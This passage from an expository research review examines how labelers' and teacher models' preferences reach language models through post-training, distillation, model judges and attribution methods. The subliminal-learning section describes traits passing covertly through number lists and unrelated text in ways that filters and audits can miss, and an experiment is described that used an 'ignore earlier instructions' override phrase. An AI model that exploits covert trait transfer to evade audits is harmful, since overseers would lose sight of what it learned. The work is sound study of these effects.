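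So even if two workforces disagreed completely, their disagreement might have almost no effect on a model trained with one common method and a large effect on a model trained with another. A developer's real comparisons should have less effect than these artificial ones, because the two answers in an ordinary pair usually take similar stances.

Bhatia and colleagues also trained on two standard preference datasets: UltraFeedback, which contains judgments by AI, and HH-RLHF, which comes from Anthropic's early work with American crowdworkers. With HH-RLHF, the model's stances on abortion stayed roughly stable under all three methods. This is a rare test using choices made by a developer's paid workers, and it suggests that their ordinary choices did little to change this model's politics. It doesn't show whether crowdworkers in another country would have had more effect.

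The paper describes "minimal to no value drift" for standard preference data in general, which is hard to reconcile with some of its own numbers. Besides the rise of 0.27 in support for climate action, training on UltraFeedback with SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18. SFT on Alpaca, the synthetic set of task instructions, raised it by 0.15, and the paper treats that as a real effect. The topics differ, but the effect of preference training clearly isn't always negligible.

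SFT still had the largest effect with ordinary data, and it worked quickly. Nearly all of the 0.38 rise in neutral answers about immigration came in the first 9% of training steps. The models' stances also broadly matched the data. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. If labelers' political opinions reach a model, they are therefore more likely to do so through the answers labelers write than through the comparisons they make. But neither dataset contains answers written by labelers, so the experiment doesn't show how opinionated such answers usually are.

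### Mixing two groups' opinions

The people who label data for a model rarely all agree. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as one group supplies more of the training data. They used questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

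Liu and colleagues used an OpenAI model to help produce 25 rewordings of each training question. They paired each rewording with the most common answer from one of two groups, and made eleven versions of each dataset, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained base models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, using SFT first and then, for some models, DPO, GRPO or both.

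Two scores describe the results. The first measures which group a model sides with:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

The second compares agreement with p, group 1's share of the training data:

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, or p − agreement if p is below 0.5

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 survey questions, the trained model gives the Democrats' answer 82 times, the Republicans' 16 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement with Democrats is 82/98, or 0.84, so its amplification is 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14. These counts are invented, but Llama's average amplification after SFT on the party questions is also 0.14.

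A model that always matched the majority in its training data would average 0.25 over the unequal mixtures. The averages below cover all three models and all three pairs of groups, when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Amplification on reworded training questions | Amplification on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
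| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |

The models exaggerated the majority's share on topics they had trained on. They usually did not do so on new questions, but they still leaned toward the group that had supplied more of the data, so learning a group's answers to some questions made its answers to others more likely. If this also holds for labelers, their opinions could affect a model's answers on subjects the labelers never saw.

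GRPO's weak amplification is surprising because Liu and colleagues used it without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, GRPO without that penalty should always end up with the majority's answer. They suggest that the training signal fades when most of a model's attempts at a question choose the same option, because those attempts earn similar rewards. DPO makes models more confident, which could weaken the signal when GRPO follows it.

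Some of the apparent exaggeration arises because the scores record only the model's most probable option. A model that had learned the 70–30 split perfectly would put 70% probability on the Democratic answer every time, and so would get an agreement score of 1. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full probabilities and found that the amplification was smaller, especially after SFT, but did not disappear.

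The alternative score can also overstate amplification, because the two groups often answer in similar ways. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes to a question. A model that says yes with 70% probability is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are, so it scores as fully Democratic. But it may only be reproducing a dataset in which 70% of the answers were the more Democratic one. The SFT results are therefore compatible with the simple theory that imitation passes on a group's habits at about their original strength.

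DPO more clearly exaggerates small differences. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, when all options are equally probable, to 1, when the model is certain. After training on an evenly split dataset, confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone but about 0.7 when DPO followed. Each question had 25 rewordings, an odd number, so one answer must have had at least a slight majority even in the evenly split dataset. DPO may have turned those small majorities into firm opinions.

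### What reasoning changes

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that reasoned before they answered. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 received a question and an answer and wrote a chain of thought that led to that answer, in 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning. Under GRPO, the models produced their own chains of thought.

The models' agreement then stayed close to the proportions in the data, so a dataset that was 70% Democratic led to roughly 70% agreement with Democrats. Models trained with the two sequences that ended in DPO agreed with the majority slightly less often than its share of the data. Reasoning removed most of the exaggeration, but agreement with a group still rose with its share of the data.

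The paper doesn't establish why. A direct answer depends on a single choice, and the model always picks the more probable option. A chain of thought involves dozens of smaller choices, and the wording of the question may steer them toward either conclusion. If that is right, reasoning works a little like drawing an answer at random from the training data. The models' confidence was close to 1 by the end of the chain whatever the mixture, which fits this explanation.

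This suggests that labelers' opinions may survive post-training in reasoning models about as strongly as they appear in the data. But the experiment used short justifications of survey answers, while R1 and similar models learn mostly from long solutions to problems. Nobody has repeated the experiment with long solutions.

### Whether later training can undo a preference

A developer that finds a political lean in its model might hire different labelers for the next round of training. To test whether that would work, Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each version further on every mixture.

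A second round of SFT was the most reliable method. A mixture with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers brought every version to equal agreement with the two parties.

DPO on a balanced mixture barely moved the models, and shifting the more partisan ones took data dominated by the other party. The standard theory predicts this, since evenly split labels don't change a model's starting odds.

Sequences with both DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct. When GRPO came last, no mixture in that final stage restored balance for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the 11 based on Alibaba's Qwen and 8 of the 11 based on the Allen Institute's OLMo. This could be partly because these models had been through two rounds of partisan training before the correction, while the models that received only SFT first had been through one.

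The order in which labelers contribute may therefore matter as much as how many there are. If an early workforce wrote example answers and a later one only compared answers, the first could leave a trace that lasts after the developer ends its contract. A researcher comparing models from before and after the change might find no difference and wrongly conclude that the first workforce had no influence.

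Early training also affected how readily a model changed its answers. Liu and colleagues told the models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions they had answered like Democrats, compared with 14% for those that had leaned Democratic from the beginning. A survey would show similar opinions in both groups, but telling them to switch could reveal something about how their training differed. Student models also acquired the preferences from their teachers' answers to ordinary tasks.

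### Shared tastes and personal ones

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would please people much more if it learned each person's taste separately, as one might expect because individuals differ more than groups. The participants were 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier.

Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second was the same Llama after DPO on the pooled choices of PRISM's participants. The third had also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it could use to adapt to that person. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the participant in its prompt.

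On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the standard one and the personalized model 5.8 points higher. Learning who had made which choices therefore added about 1.5 points. The model with a description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the standard one, largely because it wrote shorter answers.

Training on people's choices also changed the models' style. The models with this extra training wrote first answers that were, on average, 71 characters longer than those of the other two. On 10-point scales, GPT-5.4 rated their conversations 0.50 points higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend instead of a tool. Participants tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of these traits.

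People from dozens of countries thus left a clear trace of what they had in common, and their individual differences added little. A flattering model may well have learned from people's choices, but we could infer almost nothing from its flattery about where those people lived.

But PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person, which may be too few for the model to learn anyone's taste well. Kirk and colleagues also did not train separate models on the choices of different nationalities, such as Kenyans and Americans, so the small benefit of personalization doesn't show that nationality has a small effect.

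### Training toward a country

Ali and colleagues had raters in two countries and compared them in their supplement. After accounting for gender, age, politics and ethnicity, Germans did not differ significantly from Americans on any of the five qualities. The result closest to significance was for helpfulness, where Germans' odds of giving a higher rating were 14% lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.07). The Germans read translated answers, and the translation might have hidden or created a difference.

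Ali and colleagues' experiment had the best design for detecting a trace of nationality, but they did not train separate models on American and German ratings, so they did not test for one. Germany and the United States are also both rich Western countries, so similar ratings there don't imply similar ratings in Nairobi or Manila.

Da Silva and colleagues trained models on different countries' opinions, though these came from surveys instead of labelers. They took six open models, including two reasoning models from Alibaba, and made a German and a Mexican version of each. The training data paired questions from the World Values Survey with answers based on each country's overall results. They then tested the models on four questions that were not in the training data, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust.

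Training on Mexicans' opinions moved the models' average answers 0.037 closer to those of Mexicans on a scale from 0 to 1, but training on Germans' opinions moved them 0.087 further from those of Germans. Both figures come from answers the models wrote out in English.

Da Silva and colleagues also combined their measures of accuracy (matching each group's answers) and structure (reproducing which groups resemble one another) with a third, variation, into one score:

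score = (accuracy × variation × structure)^(1/3)

Variation measures whether groups differ from one another as much as they do in the survey. German training raised the combined score in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23, while Mexican training raised it in 19 and lowered it in 23. When the researchers recalculated the score within groups, such as people of the same age or education level, German training improved 42.5% of the results and Mexican training improved 40.8%.

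The median score for variation within the target countries worsened, falling from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico. This is unsurprising, since a national average contains no information about how people within a country differ.

These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose models carried a group's opinions over to new questions. The difference may arise because American party opinions fall into familiar combinations, so a model that has learned Democrats' views on several subjects can guess their views on others. But Germans' average answers to a few survey questions may not be enough to predict how often Germans attend church.

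Training on a country's opinions can therefore change a model without making it resemble that country, which is another reason an audit can miss labelers' influence.

None of these experiments used working labelers in different countries following a developer's real guidelines. Ali et al. and Kirk et al. recruited people online to give their own views, Liu et al. and da Silva et al. used survey answers, and Bhatia et al. had a model write the opposing opinions.

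A direct test with teams in, say, Nairobi and Ohio need not be expensive. Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants about $6,000 in total.

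## What students inherit from teacher models

A developer can train a reasoning model on examples written by another company's model instead of hiring labelers. The student may then pick up any habits the teacher learned from its own labelers. It may also pick up habits the teacher got from guidelines, web text or a reward, so distillation makes it even harder to trace a habit back to the people who started it.

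### Who taught whom

OpenAI's o1 was an early teacher, although OpenAI hid its chain of thought. Two months after o1's release, Huang, Zou and colleagues described in *O1 Replication Journey* (November 2024) how they prompted it to write long solutions to mathematics problems, then fine-tuned an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, on tens of thousands of these solutions. The student solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 American competition, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The one-problem lead over o1-preview could be chance, but imitation was clearly enough to roughly match it. Huang and colleagues warned that such copying was widespread and often undisclosed, though they did not fully disclose their own distillation, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

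Developers soon had a more convenient teacher in DeepSeek's R1, whose chain of thought anyone can read. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares Alibaba's models with several of R1's students, some built on Alibaba's Qwen and others on Meta's Llama. The Llama versions have an American base model and a Chinese teacher, so they aren't simply American or Chinese.

| Student | Student's developer | Teachers | Teachers' home country |
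|---|---|---|---|
| R1's distilled models | DeepSeek, using Alibaba's and Meta's models | DeepSeek-R1 | China |
| Smaller Qwen3 models | Alibaba | The largest Qwen3 model | China |
| Huang and colleagues' model | Chinese and American university researchers, using an Alibaba model | OpenAI's o1 | United States |
| Olmo 3 Think | Allen Institute for AI | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 32B | China |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Allen Institute for AI | The same models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, among others | China and United States |

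The last column gives the home countries of the companies that made the teachers. The companies' labelers may live elsewhere, since Chinese developers also hire in Kenya.

Of these models, Olmo 3 is the best documented. Ettinger and colleagues' published counts imply that QwQ-32B generated about 78% of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the smaller reasoning model, including most of the mathematics, science and code. R1 generated about 12%, mainly conversations, safety examples and multilingual text. Nearly all the rest came from two public collections that already included solutions. Opinions and refusals are most likely to come up in conversations and safety examples, so R1 may have influenced Olmo's values more than its 12% share suggests.

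### From a labeler to a student

DeepSeek's labelers wrote the company's preference for "I" into R1's early training examples. R1 then generated about 280,000 examples for Olmo 3, and SFT made each word in them more probable. The preference could have passed to Olmo 3 this way without the Allen Institute hiring a labeler.

A student could show labelers' taste more strongly than the labelers did. In the earlier example, labelers preferred formal wording 57% of the time, but the trained model used it in 94% of its answers. A student trained with SFT to imitate this model perfectly would also write formally 94% of the time.

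Adding examples from other teachers would dilute a habit such as formal writing, but perhaps not evenly. If a teacher that writes formally 94% of the time supplied 12% of the examples, and the other teachers wrote formally half the time, about 55% of all examples would be formal. But if the formal teacher's share included all the conversations, the student could still be formal in 94% of its conversations and less formal elsewhere.

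Developers' filters remove only some of what a teacher passes on. Checking for correct answers keeps correct solutions regardless of how the teacher worded them. The Allen Institute also removed responses in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, and text that named other developers. Responses with less Chinese would still pass, and searching for particular words wouldn't detect a tendency toward formal English. Rewriting the text with another model could remove the first teacher's phrasing but would introduce the second model's.

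Preference optimization should pass on less of a teacher's style than SFT does, at least as the Allen Institute used it. The favored answers came from a larger Qwen model and the rejected answers from a smaller one, so habits that the two models share should largely cancel out, leaving mostly the difference in ability. Ettinger and colleagues tested both methods on an early Olmo version with an average test score of 70.3. They found that more SFT on the larger model's reasoning lowered the score to 64.5, while using DPO with the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

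### Opinions learned from unrelated answers

A teacher's opinions might also reach a student through text that expresses no opinion. Liu and colleagues tested this with the Llama models they had trained on the survey answers of Democrats, Republicans and other groups. For each pair of groups and each training sequence, they chose two teachers, one leaning toward each group. Both teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests that don't ask for opinions: WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

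The researchers then trained three smaller models on the answers and gave them the opinion survey. They measured the gap in agreement between students of opposing teachers. If one student sided with Democrats on 54% of questions and the other on 50%, the gap would be 4 points.

| Models | Gap on topics from the teachers' training | Gap on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama teachers, 8 billion parameters | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
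| OLMo students, 1 billion | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama students, 3 billion | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen students, 1.7 billion | 1.5 | 1.0 |

On topics from the teachers' training, the students acquired 2% to 9% of their teachers' gap. Each student figure is an average over 45 pairs, and the average was positive for every test, training sequence and pair of groups. The larger gaps are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the Qwen result is less certain.

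It is less clear that the students learned opinions. When Liu and colleagues listed the survey options in reverse order, the trained models' apparent leanings usually reversed too. The teachers had evidently learned, at least in part, to favor certain option numbers. On WinoGrande, where "1" is the right answer to 51% of questions, some teachers chose it for 13% and others for 95%. A student could have copied that habit and then appeared to favor one party on a survey with numbered options.

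Liu and colleagues point out that students also acquired a lean from MMLU, which has lettered options, and from GSM8K's written solutions. The training data therefore didn't need numbered answers to produce a lean. But the survey had numbered options, so the students may still have inherited a preference for certain numbers in some other way. Reversing the survey's options would help settle whether they did.

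The experiment also kept the teachers' wrong answers in the training data, which many developers filter out. The teachers solved only 40.9% of the GSM8K problems, and the Qwen student's score on GSM8K fell from 68.9% to 29.6%. Keeping only correct answers would probably weaken the transfer, but might not stop it. A teacher that favors "1" gets more questions right when the answer is "1", so those questions would be overrepresented after filtering.

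### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student model through apparently unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers and separators, and trained a student on the rest without the cat prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often named the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for some animals, in an Alibaba model.

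They also offered a theory of why it matters that teacher and student start from the same model. In simplified form, let δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting model's. Let J describe how a small change in the weights changes the output for a given prompt. The outputs of the teacher and the untrained student then differ by about Jδ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

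change = ε × JᵀJδ

The overlap between this change and δ is ε‖Jδ‖², where ε is the step size. This cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any prompt, even a list of numbers, tends to move the student toward the teacher in general, including toward its preference for cats. The argument doesn't guarantee this if the student starts from different weights.

Later experiments mostly show that a shared starting model matters a great deal, but their results conflict on whether it is necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. Its Qwen teacher had learned to count letters, and the students trained on the teacher's answers to general instructions.

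In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models, mainly using animal preferences and lists of numbers. They counted how many students favored the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and measured the gain in preference among those students.

| Experiment | Same starting model | Different starting model |
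|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Student names cats in 57% to 80% of answers | A few percent, up from none in 1,000 |
| *Beyond Owls* | Letter-counting accuracy rises by 16.8 points | 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student |
| Tang and colleagues | 97% of students pass, with a median gain of 35.3 points | 14% pass, with a median gain of 2.5 points |

The different starting models in the last row are from the Pythia and OLMo families. The 14% is far above chance, so transfer can happen without a shared starting model. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

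*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. This pair is relevant because Qwen models taught Olmo 3. If the result also holds for reasoning text, Olmo 3 would have inherited little from Qwen beyond what is visible in the text.

However, reasoning text may pass on more of a teacher's traits than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which traits passed between model families through ordinary language, even though researchers found weak or no such transfer through numbers. Sentences can contain hints of a preference that are too subtle for a filter to catch, and any model that can process the language can learn from them.

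The students in Liu and colleagues' experiment had different base models from their teachers, and their gaps of 1.5 to 5.6 points are also small. The measures differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The Llama students came from the same family as their teachers but acquired less than the OLMo students. No student started from exactly the same model as its teacher, so the experiment can't show how much stronger the transfer would have been if they had.

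Subliminal learning is therefore most plausible when a developer trains a new model on text from one of its own earlier models. DeepSeek did this when it used R1-Zero's reasoning to train R1, and both started from the same base model. A habit in R1-Zero could have reached R1 even if labelers had removed every visible sign of it from the reasoning.

Distillation that copies the teacher's probabilities for each next token may also depend less on a shared starting model. When Tang and colleagues used this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The student's training data contained no text about bears, but it did include the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear". In a related test, a smaller Pythia model passed its preference to a larger one, but almost none of the preference transferred when the researchers excluded animal names from the probabilities.

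Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is robust. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, though Tang and colleagues still found it in a small Pythia model trained that way.

The effect also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student that acquired a preference for wolves named them in 50.4% of answers when the test prompt included the standard introduction used in training. Without the introduction, the share fell to 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training. An auditor who tested the student without the introduction could have missed most of the preference.

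### Refusals, official positions and mistaken identity

A developer that collects R1's answers as training data will also collect any refusals to discuss a subject and any responses that give the Chinese government's position on it. The Allen Institute filtered out "Chinese political values", but Ettinger and colleagues did not separately report how much this filter removed or measure how Olmo 3's answers would have differed without it.

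Their counts for Chinese characters show how much the subject of the prompts can matter. The filter removed 5.6% of R1's responses in a multilingual collection, but less than 0.01% of its responses in a collection of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. It removed only 0.04% of 1.2 million mathematics, science and code examples from QwQ-32B. Political positions probably follow a similar pattern, since a solution to an algebra problem would rarely mention Taiwan. A student trained only on a Chinese model's mathematics should therefore be much less likely to inherit its politics than one trained on its conversations.

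Refusals may be harder to detect than official positions. A filter can search for a statement about Taiwan, but a polite change of subject looks much like an ordinary safety refusal, which the developer may want to keep.

R1's students could be used to test whether refusals pass from teacher to student. A refusal by a Qwen-based student could come from either R1 or the student's Qwen base model, because both are Chinese. Llama is American, so if a Llama-based student refuses a question that R1 also refuses but the original Llama answers, the refusal would more likely come from R1. To rule out the effect of distillation in general, researchers would also need a Llama student trained on another teacher's answers to the same questions.

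Training a model only on mathematics can change how it handles other subjects. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a general Qwen model on o1's mathematical reasoning, half of it translated into Chinese, and tested it on unrelated questions. The share of acceptable answers fell from 92% to 86.5% on one safety test and rose slightly on another. The model also became somewhat better at resisting false premises. The researchers did not compare it with a student trained on another teacher's reasoning, so these changes could have come from learning to reason at length rather than from o1 in particular.

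Students may also give the wrong answer when asked who made them. Ettinger and colleagues write that preserving a heavily distilled model's identity takes "a meaningful amount of data work". They removed references to other developers and added 290 prompts about Olmo's identity. In the preference data, they filtered other identities out of the favored answers but not the rejected ones. Any rejected answer in which the model claimed to be Qwen would therefore have trained Olmo 3 not to make that claim.

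A model giving the wrong name for itself is weak evidence of distillation, because a model can also learn to call itself ChatGPT from web pages that contain answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's base training data included such pages. A model giving its correct name is even weaker evidence against distillation, since a developer can teach it the name with a few hundred examples.

### Labelers who use chatbots

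A developer can train on a teacher model's output without knowing it if labelers give their work to a chatbot. The Brazilians who asked ChatGPT to classify posts for Meta were under time pressure, and a labeler paid per task has a similar incentive to use a chatbot when writing an answer. If the labeler pasted in ChatGPT's answer, the training data would include ChatGPT's sentences recorded as the labeler's own.

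If labelers everywhere used the same chatbot, the recorded differences between workforces would shrink. Suppose group A prefers formal wording 60% of the time and group B 45%, and both let the chatbot make 40% of their choices. If the chatbot chooses formal wording 55% of the time, the recorded preferences become 58% and 49%. The labelers' own preferences haven't changed, but the recorded gap has fallen from 15 points to 9.

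Pasted text could also make a chatbot's habit look like a feature of the labelers' national English. If labelers in Nigeria pasted chatbot answers containing "delve", a developer searching its data would find the word in their work and might conclude that it came from Nigerian English. This could not have happened with InstructGPT, whose labelers worked before ChatGPT existed, but it could have happened with later models. Monitoring software like Mercor's might catch some of the pasting.

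### Models that judge in place of labelers

Developers also openly replace labelers with models. About a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning are general chat, and Qwen3 32B scores the answers to those prompts. The Allen Institute instructs it to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity. For some of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, GPT-4.1 chose the best and worst of four answers written by models from several companies.

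Such a judge has its own preferences. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of comments. They compared each model's ratings with those of 971 people, using a similarity score equal to one minus the distance measure from the value audits. A score of 1 means the model and the group gave identical ratings.

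When the models weren't told to represent anyone, they were generally most similar to White and college-educated raters. The average difference between their similarity to White raters and their similarity to Black raters was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models and 0.089 for base models. The larger difference in base models suggests that this pattern begins in general training text, before most labelers have any influence. The models came from American, French and Chinese developers, so switching from an American judge to a Chinese one might not avoid the problem.

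Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling a model to rate as a member of a particular group often made its ratings less similar to that group's, so a developer may not be able to restore a missing group's views by prompting the judge this way. When instruction-tuned models were told to rate offensiveness as a Black person would, their similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074, and the drop for Black women was 0.087.

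The models seemed to apply a stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but telling the models to rate as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet telling the models to rate as a woman raised their scores by 0.039. Base models, by contrast, generally moved closer to the group they were told to represent, which suggests that instruction tuning contributes to the problem.

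All the human raters lived in the United States, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model could stand in for labelers in Kenya or the Philippines. A developer that wanted a model to rate as Kenyans do would still need Kenyans' ratings to check it.

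## Tracing a behavior back to a group of labelers

A developer that kept its training data and a record of who labeled each example could trace a behavior in the finished model back to the labels that produced it. Data attribution methods do this by estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a behavior. Researchers have applied them to single examples, individual crowdworkers and the output of particular teacher models.

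### Retraining without a group's labels

The most direct method is to delete a group's labels, train the model again and compare the two models. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, define the effect of removing a group S as:

effect = f(model trained without S) − f(model trained on all the data)

Here f is any number that describes the behavior, such as how often the model writes "it is" instead of "it's". Other attribution methods estimate this effect, so retraining is the standard for judging them.

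Meeting this standard takes a lot of computation. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, describes retraining a language model once for every example as prohibitive. A common shortcut is to retrain on subsets of the data and check whether a method's scores predict the results, but even that takes hundreds of runs. A developer interested in a single vendor needs far fewer, though each run must repeat every training stage from the first one that used the vendor's labels.

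Removing a group's work can also remove the questions it labeled. If a team in Lagos labeled all the medical questions, a model retrained without that team's work may be worse at medicine because those questions are missing, regardless of who labeled them. It is better to keep the questions and replace only the labels.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates the result of retraining from the trained model alone. Suppose training has found the weights θ with the lowest average loss over N examples, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits example z. At that point the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction. Now give z a small extra weight ε. The best weights shift by Δθ, to wherever the slope is zero again:

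H Δθ + ε ∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0

∇L is the gradient, or list of slopes, of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for the shift gives Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). Each example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of f gives the estimated change in behavior:

change in f from removing z ≈ (1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

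The loss gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives the direction in which the weights shift when z is removed from training. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ adjusts this shift for the rest of the data, making it smaller in directions where the average loss curves steeply and larger where it is nearly flat. The gradient ∇f converts the adjusted shift into a change in behavior. A label can therefore move the weights a long way and still have no influence on f, if f doesn't change in that direction.

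Researchers usually estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' influences, but this sum can be wrong. For example, a model might have one weight, θ, and learn the average of 100 labels for how formal an answer should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixty labels from group A average 0.60 and forty from group B average 0.45, so the model outputs 0.54. Without group B's labels, it would output 0.60, an actual change of 0.06.

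If the loss is half the squared difference between θ and a label y, then H is 1 and the gradient for each label is 0.54 − y, which averages 0.09 over group B's labels. The behavior is θ itself, so ∇f is also 1. The estimated change is 40 × 0.09 / 100, or 0.036, which is only 60% of the real change.

The estimate is too small because it still divides by 100 when only 60 labels remain. In this example, it equals the real effect multiplied by the share of the data that remains. It is 1% too low when one average group B label is removed and 40% too low when all 40 are removed, so attribution can understate influence the most for the vendors that supplied the most data.

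Replacing group B's labels with group A's avoids this particular error. If group A had also labeled group B's forty items and again averaged 0.60, the total would stay at 100 labels, and the estimate and the real change would both be 0.06. But a developer can make this calculation only if it paid both groups to label the same items.

Koh and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets, built 1,700 groups of examples from each, some containing a quarter of the data, and compared each group's estimated influence with the result of retraining without it. The estimates were usually too small, but they ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. They also estimated the influence of each crowdworker who contributed to a dataset of sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other. A worker's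 influence was unrelated to how many examples they contributed, so a vendor's share of the labels may be a poor guide to its effect on a model.

Adding up influences also leaves out interactions between examples, such as when near-identical labels matter only as a group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples. The resulting estimates matched retraining better than the plain sum did on six combinations of datasets and small models. But the extra term would not fix the example with 100 labels, because it corrects for curvature in f, and the error there is in the estimated weight shift.

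### From small classifiers to language models

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, so influence functions for language models rely on approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used one called EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. It found that influence became more abstract in larger models, but fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order. The method might therefore miss the influence of a labeler who made the same point in a different order.

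TRAK, another method from 2023, compresses the gradients. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to a manageable list while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. In simplified form, the score of an example is:

score(z) = g(f)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) and g(f) are the compressed gradients of the example and the behavior, and G contains those of all the training examples. The middle factor serves the same purpose as the inverse Hessian, discounting directions that many examples share. However, Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, calculates that compressing gradients to 128 numbers would add errors of about 0.09 to the similarity between two gradients, about as large as the signal in that study.

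Text matching needs no gradients. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's Olmo models for passages that match a model's answer word for word. A match shows only where the model could have learned a phrase. "Delve into", for example, would match web pages, medical abstracts and labelers' answers. A general tendency to use formal English may also leave no long phrase to search for.

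It is doubtful that any of these scores predicts a language model's behavior well. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this partly to approximation errors and to training that stops before reaching a minimum. The deeper problem, they argue, is that a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behavior.

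Jiao and colleagues found no method that was best at every task, and a simple classifier sometimes matched or beat attribution. In one test, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Attribution methods became much less accurate when the harmless data included safe answers to similar requests. Two workforces that followed the same guidelines would presumably be even harder to tell apart.

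### Reasoning data

Influence studies suggest that models learn methods of reasoning from many examples. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the documents that influenced two models' answers. Answers to different factual questions depended on mostly different documents, but a document that influenced the answer to one math problem often had a similar influence on answers to others of the same type. Many of these documents showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. If labelers' worked solutions have the same effect, one labeler's method could affect a model's answers to many problems the labeler never saw.

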